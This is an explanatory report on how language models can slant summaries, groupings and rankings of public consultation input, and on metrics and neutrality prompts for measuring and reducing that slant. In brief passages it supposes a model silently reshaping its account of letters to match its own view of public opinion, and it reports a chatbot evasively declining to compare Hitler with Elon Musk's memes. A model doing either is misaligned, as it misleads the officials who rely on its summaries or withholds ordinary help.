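# Reducing ideological slant when language models summarise, group and rank public input

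## What does it mean for a machine's account of public input to be slanted?

Governments often ask the public for its views before they make a decision. A US federal agency that wants to change a regulation usually has to publish a draft and take written comments on it. British ministries and councils run consultations, and civic platforms collect short statements and let people vote on them. Public input is the comments, consultation responses, votes and deliberation statements that people submit to inform a decision. There is often far more of it than any official can read, so staff sort and condense it, increasingly with language models.

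A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, such as to summarise a letter, group it with similar letters, or label it as for or against a proposal. An account of public input, whether a person or a program wrote it, is slanted when it systematically favours one political side in what it includes, how much room it gives each view, or how it words things. Selection slant is a bias in which comments, arguments or quotations the account includes, and framing slant is a bias in the wording, tone or order used to present them. Either kind reduces the account's fidelity, which is how accurately it reports what people submitted, including how strongly they feel and what share of them holds each view.

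### Who uses these tools

*All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems in US federal agencies, including the Department of the Interior's Public Comment Analysis Tool, the Department of Energy's PermitAI and the Department of Justice's Docketscope. Docketscope flags duplicate and computer-generated submissions, clusters comments by topic and picks out the substantive arguments that an agency must legally consider. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began work in July 2023 on a tool that labels each comment's stance, according to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) inventory of AI projects. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported that the Department of Transportation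 uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said that it may use AI to help read and answer comments (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*).

The UK government's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Departments now join a waiting list for the tool, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) schedules the full rollout for 2027. English councils have piloted a similar tool, PlanAI, on local plan consultations, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

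The harm a slanted account can do depends on how officials use it. One official interviewed by Erickson (2026) uses AI "kind of like an indexing tool" to find the right place in the letters before reading them, so a slanted index would waste some of the official's time. The US agency for children and families had a model tag comments by topic, sentiment and intent and write first drafts of the summaries, in a project it has since retired (HHS, *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*). If nobody checks a slanted draft against the letters, the slant reaches the person making the decision.

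### One consultation, step by step

The council of Eastmere, an invented city, proposes to cap yearly rent rises at 3 per cent. It receives 6,000 submissions, 3,600 for the cap and 2,400 against.

Slant can enter before a model summarises anything, when staff choose which submissions go into the system, and it can be deliberate. GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that the civil rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warned at a July 2026 panel that officials could have a tool ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He had in mind a 2025 case in which federal cost-cutters prompted ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters each, whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes. An instruction to ignore certain comments would slant the account of public input even if the model had no slant of its own.

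Next, software removes the duplicates. Suppose that 2,400 of Eastmere's supporters sent in a tenants' union letter word for word, while the landlords' association gave its members talking points to put in their own words. Tools that group duplicates by matching text, like the federal pilot in the CDO Council's *Comment Analysis*, will reduce the 2,400 union letters to one and leave the landlords' letters alone. The file now holds 1,201 submissions for the cap and 2,400 against, so support has fallen from 60 to 33 per cent without anyone lying. Real files can shrink a lot too. Of the 9,438 comments that Kim and colleagues downloaded from two federal rulemakings, 6,923 dropped out as near-duplicates. Combining duplicates is sensible for someone who wants to know which arguments people made, but it distorts weight when the count of copies gets lost and a later step treats the remaining file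 as a tally.

Slant can also enter at the next step, when the model groups responses. Long letters usually have to be divided first into sections that each express one idea, which staff at PNNL, the national laboratory that developed PermitAI, call "bracketing". Consult finds a set of themes in the responses and then maps those themes back onto each response, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*. In Eastmere, a model might produce three themes for the supporters (affordability, security, displacement) and only one for the opponents, "landlord concerns", although the opponents wrote about new building, repairs and the income of retired people who let out one flat. That label also makes an argument about housing supply look like a complaint from an interested party. Stance labels are equally prone to error: a letter that opens with sympathy for tenants and then opposes the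 cap can easily be counted as supporting it.

Writing a summary involves choosing how much space to give each view, which view to put first and which verbs to use. These choices can slant a summary that mentions both sides and gets every fact right. An example is "Tenants described their fear of losing their homes, while some landlords claimed the cap would reduce investment." The word "described" presents the tenants' account as true, while "claimed" casts doubt on the landlords' argument. "Some" makes the landlords sound like a small group, which they may not be, and the tenants' view comes first.

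If the council wants, say, the twenty most useful comments, the model then ranks them. It has to apply some notion of "useful", and if that notion favours one side's style or conclusions, the top twenty will too. Last, an aide asks for a one-page brief. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay by Beth Simone Noveck for Reboot Democracy, makes the general point that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. Minority positions are at particular risk, a known weakness of model-written summaries of deliberations. Slant at one step can also carry into the next. An argument that lost its own theme at the grouping stage is unlikely to get a sentence in the brief, and the official reading it can't tell that the argument ever existed. Nobody has measured how much small slants add up across these steps. Kim and colleagues tested only summarising and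 leave the question open.

### Why most models lean left

All of this could happen with a politically neutral model or a human team. But most language models are not neutral, which raises the concern that their errors will favour one side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models through political role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39.

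*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) comes closer to a consultation than role-play does, because it examines how models distribute emphasis in ordinary prose. The study put neutral questions on 28 debate topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, to eight models and compared the answers with a roughly even list of arguments for each side. All eight gave more priority and more space to socially libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, and to economically left arguments than to right ones. On social topics, 62.5 per cent of answers opened with a libertarian argument. The models raised the opening argument only to reject it in 9.6 per cent of answers that began with an authoritarian argument, against 2.0 per cent of those that began with a libertarian one. The economic results are weaker because they rest on only nine topics. These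 were chatbot answers, for which the models supplied the arguments themselves. In a summary the public supplies them, which ought to leave less room for slant, but the model still chooses what order to put them in, how much space to give each and whether to dismiss any.

The lean probably comes, at least in part, from the text that models learn from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three families of models whose data are open to inspection. Most documents had no political leaning, but among those that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to one in the bulk text used for early training. The smaller datasets for later training, where models learn to converse and to match human preferences, contained less political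 content but were more lopsided, at roughly 4.5 and 6.3 to one.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with the positions of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already showed the pattern before the later training that teaches them how to behave, which counts against the popular explanation that companies add the lean at that stage. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the data cause the lean, because they didn't change the data and check whether the models' positions changed too.

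Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the usual exception to the common leftward lean, but the findings on it conflict. In *PoliticsBench* it averaged −7.8, slightly conservative, but its scores varied so much that the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found Grok 4 on the libertarian left with the other models, though only barely on some economic measures. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the wider evidence on Grok as mixed, and reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek shares the common lean on domestic questions but differs on geopolitics. Text by xAI's model can tilt right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares two encyclopedias' accounts of an Ohio governor signing an abortion ban. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia, which xAI's model writes, opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".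 A classifier for political text estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives as near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's.

What counts as "left" also varies by country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six chatbots and the 2026 Swedish election, contrasts its results with a similar US test in which every model leaned towards the Democrats, and suggests that a country's own political spectrum affects the measured lean. The chatbots also generally followed explicit instructions to write for or against something, so the lean is a default that instructions can override.

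### Does the lean reach the summaries?

A model whose questionnaire answers lean one way can still summarise fairly. The most direct test of whether models do so is in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, for which Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) collected 20,344 US news articles on five issues and had four models write three summaries of each: one in line with Democratic views, one with Republican views, and one neutral. They then checked which partisan summary the neutral one resembled.

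To measure slant, Vijay and colleagues used a classifier, a program that learns to tell two sets of texts apart. The less often it succeeds, the more alike the two sets are. Their Polarization Index, P, is the classifier's success rate at separating neutral summaries from Democratic ones minus its success rate at separating neutral summaries from Republican ones. For example, if those rates were 86 and 90 per cent, P would be −4. A negative P means that the neutral summaries are closer to the Democratic ones. They found a negative average P on all five issues.

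| Issue | Average P (%) | Largest P (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control and gun rights | −3.63 | −9.49 |
| Healthcare | −3.09 | −6.14 |
| Abortion | −2.79 | −4.30 |
| Immigration | −2.57 | −5.66 |
| LGBTQ+ issues | −2.05 | −2.98 |

One of their examples is an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The supposedly neutral summary said that the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control", almost exactly as the Democratic version did.

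The direction is consistent, but the averages are small and the models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2) date from 2023, several generations ago. The index also compares a model's neutral summary only with the partisan summaries the same model writes, never with the article. If a model writes Republican summaries as caricature and Democratic ones in a moderate tone, P can be negative even when the neutral summary is faithful. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) offers some support from material closer to public comments. It cites a study in which three still older models favoured left-of-centre positions when they summarised opinions from social media.

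The best evidence on actual public comments is a study by Kim and colleagues, which tested whether a summary changes when only the commenter's identity changes. They took 182 comments on two federal environmental rulemakings, removed every sign of who had written them, and added a line giving a name and a job. They used sixteen names that signalled race and gender, and two jobs, financial analyst and street vendor, which made 32 identities for each comment. They gave these versions, and one with no identity, to eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta with only an instruction to summarise. Including further versions with spelling and grammar mistakes, they collected over 106,000 summaries.

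Only the commenter's job had a consistent effect. Gender made no difference, and the effects of race depended on the particular name used. When the street vendor signed the comment, the summary kept about 1 per cent less of the original meaning (by an automatic measure of similarity), its tone was about 3 per cent more positive, and it read 0.7 of a school grade simpler. These effects are small, but the loss of meaning occurred in all eight models, from roughly 0.9 per cent for Google's to 1.3 per cent for Anthropic's, and some individual cases were much worse than the average. One model summarised a comment to the EPA in detail when it had no name on it, but when the same text came from a "street vendor", the model said only that it offered no further substantive feedback.

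Strictly speaking, this is not political slant, since Kim and colleagues never varied anyone's politics. It becomes political slant when jobs and opinions are correlated. In Eastmere, if the people who mention low-status jobs are mostly tenants who want the cap, the loss falls on their side, opposite to the models' usual lean. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a 2025 abstract, did vary political affiliation, among other details, and reports that framing shifted with it. This is an initial result, and the abstract gives no figure for that shift alone.

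### Random error and lopsided turnout

Many mistakes don't favour any political side. When the British government evaluated Consult on the water review, two groups of experienced human reviewers agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. Their disagreement need not be political, because sorting letters into themes is a matter of judgement. Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 per cent of the time. That is reassuring about its accuracy but does not measure slant, since a tool could be right on 83 letters in a hundred and err towards the same party on the other 17.

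Slanted and undirected errors affect the totals differently. If a model mislabels a tenth of Eastmere's letters on each side, measured support falls only from 60 per cent to 58, because most of the errors cancel. If it mislabels only a tenth of the opponents, measured support rises to 64 per cent, and collecting more letters won't correct it. Undirected error can also distort the totals when opinion is very uneven. With a 90–10 split, the same one-in-ten error rate on both sides makes the 10 per cent minority appear to be 18 per cent.

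The people who write in are also rarely a fair sample of the public. Organised campaigns can flood a consultation with form letters, and Corcoran (2023) cites a count as high as 21.7 million comments, though the average US rulemaking draws far fewer. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that a high count can hide the few useful ones.

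So a summary that reports 60 per cent support among Eastmere's letters is faithful to them even if most of Eastmere opposes the idea. The summary should give supporters 60 per cent of the space (proportional representation) if the council wants to gauge the response, or half of it (equal representation) if the council wants to hear the arguments. Giving each side half the space and letting the reader infer that opinion is evenly split would be false balance. The council needs a survey to find out what the city as a whole thinks. A model that adjusted its account of the letters to match its own estimate of public opinion, without saying so, would add a slant that nobody in Eastmere had asked for or could check.

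## How can a real reduction in slant be told from a change in its form?

A remedy for slant can succeed by one measure and fail by another. For example, instructing a model to treat both sides fairly might even out the space they get but make the summary a worse record of what people wrote. Checking whether slant has gone or only changed form requires several measures and some idea of what each one misses.

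Many of the measures come from research on news. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 models summarise sets of articles and scored the summaries for fairness in five ways. Each set covered one event and included left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. The articles had no political labels, so the study gave each one its publisher's rating from AllSides, a company that rates the leanings of news outlets. Public comments usually take a side openly, so the measures suit them at least as well as they suit news, but the scores from news don't apply to comments.

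### How much room each side gets

Suppose Eastmere now proposes to close its main shopping street to cars and receives 1,000 comments, 700 opposed and 300 in favour. A model writes a 20-sentence summary in which each sentence reports one side's view.

Equal representation would give each side ten sentences. The usual measure is the equality gap, the largest share of the summary that any side gets minus the smallest. Proportional representation would give the opponents 14 sentences and the supporters six. Huang and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a summary departs from proportional representation. It is the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one set of shares into another, counting each share moved times how far it moves. If left, centre and right are placed in that order, one step apart, moving a tenth of the text from left to centre gives a distance of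 0.1, and moving it from left to right gives 0.2. With only two sides, one step apart, the distance is the difference between a side's share of the comments and its share of the summary.

If opponents wrote a share *p* of the comments and get a share *q* of the summary, the equality gap is |2*q* − 1| and the proportional distance is |*p* − *q*|. In Eastmere, *p* is 0.7.

| Sentences opposing / supporting | Equality gap | Proportional distance |
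|---|---|---|
| 14 / 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 / 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 18 / 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 / 14 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No summary of these comments can score zero on both measures, because that is possible only when the public is evenly split. Starting from 14/6, each sentence moved from the opponents to the supporters lowers the equality gap by 0.1 and raises the distance by 0.05. So a test that reports only the equality gap will count false balance as an improvement.

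Neither number shows the direction of the error. The 14/6 and 6/14 summaries have the same equality gap, although 6/14 turns a large majority into a minority. The 10/10 and 18/2 summaries have the same proportional distance, although one under-represents supporters and the other opponents. Using the signed difference *q* − *p* fixes this, giving −0.2 for 10/10 and +0.2 for 18/2. Averaging it over many consultations also separates slant from undirected error. To measure political slant, the sign has to follow left and right rather than for and against, since proposals come from both parties.

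The shares are less reliable than the calculations based on them. For the equality gap, Huang and colleagues had a classifier label every sentence as left, right or centre. In a 20-sentence summary, one wrong label can move the gap by 0.1. For the proportional distance, they ran the classifier on the whole summary and treated its confidence in each label as that side's share. This is a rough substitute, because 70 per cent confidence that a text leans left doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the text does. A council with one short summary to check would do better to have a person label and count the sentences.

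### What the shares leave out

A 14/6 summary can still be badly slanted. For example, one opponent might write, "My mother uses a wheelchair and can't get from the car park to the pharmacy," and dozens of others might make the same point. The summary turns this into "Some residents raised concerns about convenience." From the supporters' letters it produces "Closing the street would let children walk to school without dodging delivery vans." If the other sentences follow the same pattern, the opponents still get 70 per cent of the summary and the proportional distance is still 0, but the summary loses most of the force of what they wrote.

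One way to look for framing slant is to compare the sentiment of a summary with that of its sources. Huang and colleagues took the two names that came up most often in both the articles and the summary, had a classifier judge whether the text was positive, negative or neutral towards each, and measured the distance between the results for the articles and for the summary. A small distance means that the summary is about as positive or negative towards those people and organisations as the sources were. For public comments, groups such as shopkeepers, drivers or disabled residents could take the place of names. This measure might still miss the wheelchair sentence, which is polite but loses the strength of feeling in the letters. A person with the letters at hand would notice that loss sooner than a sentiment classifier would.

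Huang and colleagues also calculate the share of sentences with a neutral tone, which is probably the easiest measure to misuse. If Eastmere's letters are furious, a summary written entirely in calm sentences scores very high on neutral tone but low on matching the sentiment of its sources.

Coverage is how much of the source material survives in the summary. In the news study, it is the proportion of names in the articles, excluding dates and numbers, that also appear in the summary. For a consultation, the proportion of distinct arguments would be more useful. If Eastmere's opponents made twelve different arguments and all 14 summary sentences given to them are about parking, the shares are perfect but the summary covers only one of the twelve arguments. Coverage can also differ between groups of people, as it did for the comments signed by a street vendor.

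Factual support is how well the source material backs up the claims in the summary. Huang and colleagues estimated it with AlignScore, a program that rates how consistent one text is with another. A good score indicates that the summary hasn't invented claims, but the summary may still leave out views. For example, one that consists entirely of true statements about the supporters' views could score very well.

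Perceived slant is the side that readers think a text favours. Readers can notice loaded wording that software misses, and one could even define neutrality as approval by both sides. But people who see only the summary can't tell whether it left out an argument, and some may find an even 10/10 split fairer than an accurate one.

Of the model families in the news study, Llama 3 did best at keeping proportions and sentiment, while Gemma 3 did best at keeping names.

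### Proportional to what?

Measuring proportional distance requires a baseline to compare the summary with, and a baseline of "700 against 300" rests on an unstated decision about who to count. The figures could refer to submissions, to the people who made them or to the population.

In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on banning tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later and on measures against youth vaping, and it received 118,756 responses. According to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), automated programs had sent 90,835 of them, which officials discarded as fraudulent. The data in these responses didn't match the route a person would take through the form, and many were duplicates that arrived in rapid bursts from a few internet addresses.

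Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using the published reports and a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports their main finding, that removing the fraudulent responses reversed the apparent balance of opinion on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the paper's figures. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent would have seemed to oppose restrictions. Among the 27,921 valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported them and 18 per cent disagreed. So a summary that gave opponents 81.3 per cent of its space would have a proportional distance of 0 from the full set of responses and about 0.63 from the valid set, even if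 the model had no slant.

The case for fraud looks strong. All but two of the 90,835 responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9 per cent of those opposed the restrictions. Still, Bot Mutiny explains that Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the classification because the health department refused to release the metadata. They also couldn't tell who was responsible. The study doesn't identify the technology that sent the responses. Some press coverage blamed AI, but a simple script can tick boxes. None of the fraudulent responses contained written text, so a language model that summarised only the written answers would have been unaffected, while the tallies printed next to its summary would have been reversed. A campaign that used AI to write varied letters would affect the summary too.

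Campaign responses from real people also complicate the count. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, all but 2,444 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26 per cent of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation contained wording from an industry-led campaign's template. Someone who borrows a template may hold the view sincerely, so deleting these letters would remove real people from the count. Health groups also recruit respondents. In *Have your say on tobacco and vape packaging appearance and display*, the British anti-smoking charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) warned that industry campaigns might skew a later consultation and urged its own supporters to respond.

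The valid responses also don't match the population. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48 per cent of the individuals who responded but 26 per cent of the population, according to the UK government. Only 248 of the 27,025 individuals, under 1 per cent, were aged 13 to 17, compared with nearly 6 per cent of the population. The mismatch affects the findings on at least one question, whether higher prices would reduce youth vaping. Overall, 42.2 per cent of respondents said yes and 50.4 per cent said no, but 70.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 17 said yes. A summary in proportion to responses would give the teenagers a sentence at most, though an official might reasonably want more, since the policy was about them.

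The government applied another rule to the 307 respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry. It summarised their views throughout its report but gave them no weight in the decision, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry. The space a report gives to views can therefore differ from their influence on the decision, as long as the report makes this clear.

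For most written summaries, the sensible baseline is probably the people who took part, with form letters counted as signatures and any exclusions recorded. Other baselines are defensible, but "proportional" means very little until whoever writes the summary names the baseline.

### Can any account be neutral?

The choice of baseline is one case of a general problem. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no AI system can be fully neutral, for reasons that would also apply to a human author. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate position is still a position. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone ranks equally highly. One can't establish neutrality from effects, which are uncertain, or from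 intentions, which are hidden. AI systems also face technical obstacles. People with views of their own produce and select the training data, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, match each user's politics, or disclose its general lean. Across the market, many models with different leanings can coexist. Fisher and colleagues rate each approach on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's freedom to choose, and none does well on all five. For example, presenting all reasonable viewpoints is fair,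 but someone has to decide what is reasonable, the answers get long, and weak positions can look as credible as strong ones.

Some of this argument is weaker when the task is to summarise public input. A chatbot that answers a question about road closures has no agreed standard to be faithful to, whereas Eastmere's summary can be checked against a file of 1,000 comments. Whether 700 of them oppose the closure and whether anyone mentioned wheelchairs are matters of fact. The point about moderate positions still applies. "Residents had mixed views" sounds neutral, but it is also a claim, and it describes a 70–30 split poorly. The council's choice between equal and proportional room also depends on values, as does the choice of whose comments count towards the proportions.

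Treating all users alike does best in their comparison, failing only on the user's freedom to choose. Formally, a model should give nearly the same output for the same request, whatever information about the person accompanies it. Kim and colleagues' experiment with commenters' names and jobs came very close to testing this. Such a test is useful because it doesn't require knowing what the ideal summary looks like. If two summaries of the same words don't match, at least one of them is flawed.

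### Asking for the same thing from both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It would fail if one party got three paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and it separately records how often answers acknowledge the opposing view and how often the model refuses.

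In November 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Those models are now old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October the company reported 99 per cent for all three of its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new score. It tested two Claude models on 36 pairs of its own, and a judge model from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since even a perfect 36 is compatible with a failure rate of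 about 8 per cent.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model on OpenAI's own test. On Anthropic's test, the same model ranked behind four of its five rivals. These results are compatible, because the first compares GPT-5 with its predecessors and the second with competitors, but they show how little can be concluded from a developer's headline score.

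The grading involves judgement too. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main grader and found that GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85 per cent. The models may agree more because they are more consistent than people, or because they overlook the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. By that standard, a model could improve its score by answering one side blandly, much as the opponents' case in Eastmere was reduced to "concerns about convenience".

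A high score on paired requests is also weak evidence of how a model summarises. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) states that political answers should be "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced". The paired test mainly measures balance, and it covers mostly US politics and one short exchange at a time. A model may write equally good essays for either party on request and still lean when it has to choose what to put first, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found with neutral questions. Bot Mutiny mentions a study that made models choose candidates in the 2026 US midterms. Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent of the time. OpenAI objects that the test doesn't reflect how ChatGPT behaves.

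Paired testing could be adapted to consultations fairly easily. Eastmere could take its 1,000 comments and keep the arguments but change how many people made them, so that 700 now support the closure and 300 oppose it. If the model writes "most residents" for one majority and "many residents" for the other, the difference comes from the model.

### A test for every remedy

The practical test is to run the model on the same comments with and without the remedy, several times each because the output varies, and check whether any measure gets worse while another improves. Suppose that Eastmere's model first gives the opponents 11 sentences and the supporters 9. The equality gap is 0.1 and the proportional distance is 0.15. When instructed to be fair to both sides, the model gives each side 10 sentences, so the gap falls to 0 but the distance rises to 0.2. Anyone who measured only the gap would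 count this as a success, although the summary is now further from the balance of views in the comments.

If a different instruction produces 14 and six, but the summary now covers five of the opponents' twelve arguments rather than nine, a selection slant has replaced the slant in how much room each side gets. If the model writes 14 and six, still covers nine arguments, invents nothing, and words each side's case about as strongly as the letters did, the reduction is real as far as anyone can measure.

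Equality and proportionality have to be treated separately, because with a 70–30 split, improving one usually worsens the other. The council has to choose between them and name its baseline before it sees any results. Otherwise it can nearly always find a measure by which the remedy worked.

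## Does telling a model to be neutral make its summaries less slanted?

The easiest remedy for slant is a neutrality prompt, a sentence added to the model's instructions that tells it to be impartial or to represent all sides fairly. It needs no new software or training, and it works with commercial models, whose inner workings a council can't change. Neutrality prompts mostly affect the tone of what models write and how much space each side gets. In the most detailed test on summaries, they also made the coverage slightly worse.

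### How an instruction acts on a model

A model chooses each word using probabilities based on all the text it is given, including the instructions. Adding "be impartial" makes some phrases more likely, such as "supporters argue", and others less likely, such as "the urgent need for". It doesn't add a step to check the summary against the letters, and it doesn't remove the effects of training.

Instructions can shift a model's political positions considerably. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) measured the political positions of several models under standing instructions that spanned the ideological range. The instructions explained between 88 and 96 per cent of the variation on each of four political axes, and the choice of model explained under 3 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the instructions' share is high partly because the researchers designed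 them to produce a wide spread of positions.

A model can probably follow an instruction to take a side more easily than an instruction to be neutral. If told to "answer as a socialist", it can imitate a large body of existing writing. "Be neutral" doesn't specify what counts as neutral, so the model has to infer that from the same training that produced its slant.

### Readers see less slant in neutral answers

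In the largest test of a neutrality prompt, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models in 2025, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They showed members of the public pairs of anonymous answers and asked about the answers' slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments, and both Democrats and Republicans rated nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats. Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated as close to neutral.

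The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance when answering. The new answers were more ambivalent and used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. For example, an Alibaba model without the instruction answered yes to abolishing the death penalty and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model with the instruction gave strong arguments for both sides and wrote that the country had reached no consensus. People saw less slant in the neutral answers and thought they were better. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

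Neutral answers seem to appeal to both parties. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about a later round of the research, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted.

But these were answers to questions, not summaries. An ambivalent answer about the death penalty is reasonable, because people disagree about it largely over values, and the answer doesn't have to reflect a set of public comments. In Eastmere, 700 of the 1,000 comments opposed closing the shopping street. A summary that called the issue "complex" and described "both sides" might seem less slanted to readers but tell them less about what people wrote. Hall makes a related point about facts. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", and in his essay he recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler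 or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm.

Calmer wording doesn't always change how readers see a text, either. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, asked 179 US Republicans to rate ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In some of the headlines, a model had replaced emotive words with moderate synonyms. This made no difference to how much readers trusted a headline, whether they thought it told the whole story, or whether they were willing to consider its view. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three measures without any backlash from liberals. Reframing is much riskier with public input, because the framing is part of what the person submitted.

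Feroz and Kunst also had six models simulate the readers. The simulated conservatives responded well to the synonyms, but the real ones hadn't. A council that tested its neutrality prompt on simulated residents could easily be misled about how real residents would respond.

### Four prompts for summarising the news

The news study by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, is the most detailed test of neutrality prompts on summaries. It covers 181 events, 742 articles and 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all of which anyone can download.

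When given equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and a plain request for a summary, the models devoted between 4 and 22 per cent of the summary to centrist content, rather than a third. Most models over-represented right-leaning content, which made up as much as 66 per cent of the summary in the largest Gemma model. Vijay and colleagues found the opposite slant in their news summaries, possibly because the models or the classifiers differed. A council that told its model to "correct for left-wing bias" would therefore be guessing at the direction of the slant.

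Even when asked to be neutral, models can differ in the slant of their summaries. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 political reports from centrist outlets. The models differed in how closely their summaries resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events.

Huang and colleagues compared the plain request with four neutrality prompts, and they report the fairness results for a mid-sized model from each family.

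| Prompt | What it tells the model | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Separate fact from opinion, balance the perspectives, favour no position | Proportions generally closer to the sources |
| Fair-summariser role | Be an unbiased assistant who favours no viewpoint | Proportions generally closer to the sources |
| Step-by-step guidance | Identify each side, report one-sided articles proportionally, note other views, add no opinion | Most consistent across models; smallest gain in neutral tone |
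| Source labels | Use each publisher's name and leaning, keep proportions and sentiment, invent no missing views | Largest gain in neutral tone; largest loss of quality |

The step-by-step guidance did best because its results were consistent, not because it had the largest effects. The other prompts improved some measures and worsened others, depending on the model. Results for the equality gap were mixed.

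In all three families, sentiment towards the most frequently mentioned people and organisations hardly changed, whichever prompt the model received. If an article was neutral about a politician but the plain summary was hostile, asking for fairness usually didn't remove the hostility. Huang and colleagues suspect that models encode such attitudes too deeply for an instruction to change, but they didn't test this.

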